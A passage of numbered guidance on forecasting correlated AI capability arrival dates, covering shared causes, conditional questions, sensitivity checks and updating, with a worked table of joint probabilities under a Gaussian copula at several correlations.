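3. **Name the shared causes.** List which capabilities depend on each one, such as computing power, a training method or government permission. If a single event could stop everything, give it its own probability instead of hiding it in a correlation.

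4. **Ask conditional questions.** One option is "If A came four years early, how much earlier would you expect B?" If the dates are equally uncertain, an answer of two years implies a correlation of 0.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a way to choose the events. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and had them look for questions, resolving by 2030, that would change their beliefs most on average. Near-certain events rarely qualify.

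5. **Calculate the result for low, middle and high correlations.** If the answer hardly changes, there is no need to argue about the correlation. If it changes a lot, publish all three results.

6. **Revise every date when one capability arrives or misses its date.** Allow for the capabilities that are still missing, and reconsider the correlation if the gaps keep growing.

Suppose a target needs three capabilities in parallel that have 90%, 70% and 50% chances of arriving by 2035. The table uses the Gaussian copula with the same correlation for every pair. The last column gives the forecast after the forecaster learns that the second capability will arrive in time.

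| Correlation | All three arrive by 2035 | All three, once the second is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (for comparison) | 32% | 45% |
| 0.3 (low) | 37% | 53% |
| 0.7 (middle) | 45% | 64% |
| 0.9 (high) | 49% | 70% |

The gap between the low-correlation and high-correlation forecasts grows from 12 points to 17 after the news, because the forecasters also disagree about what the second capability's success means for the other two.
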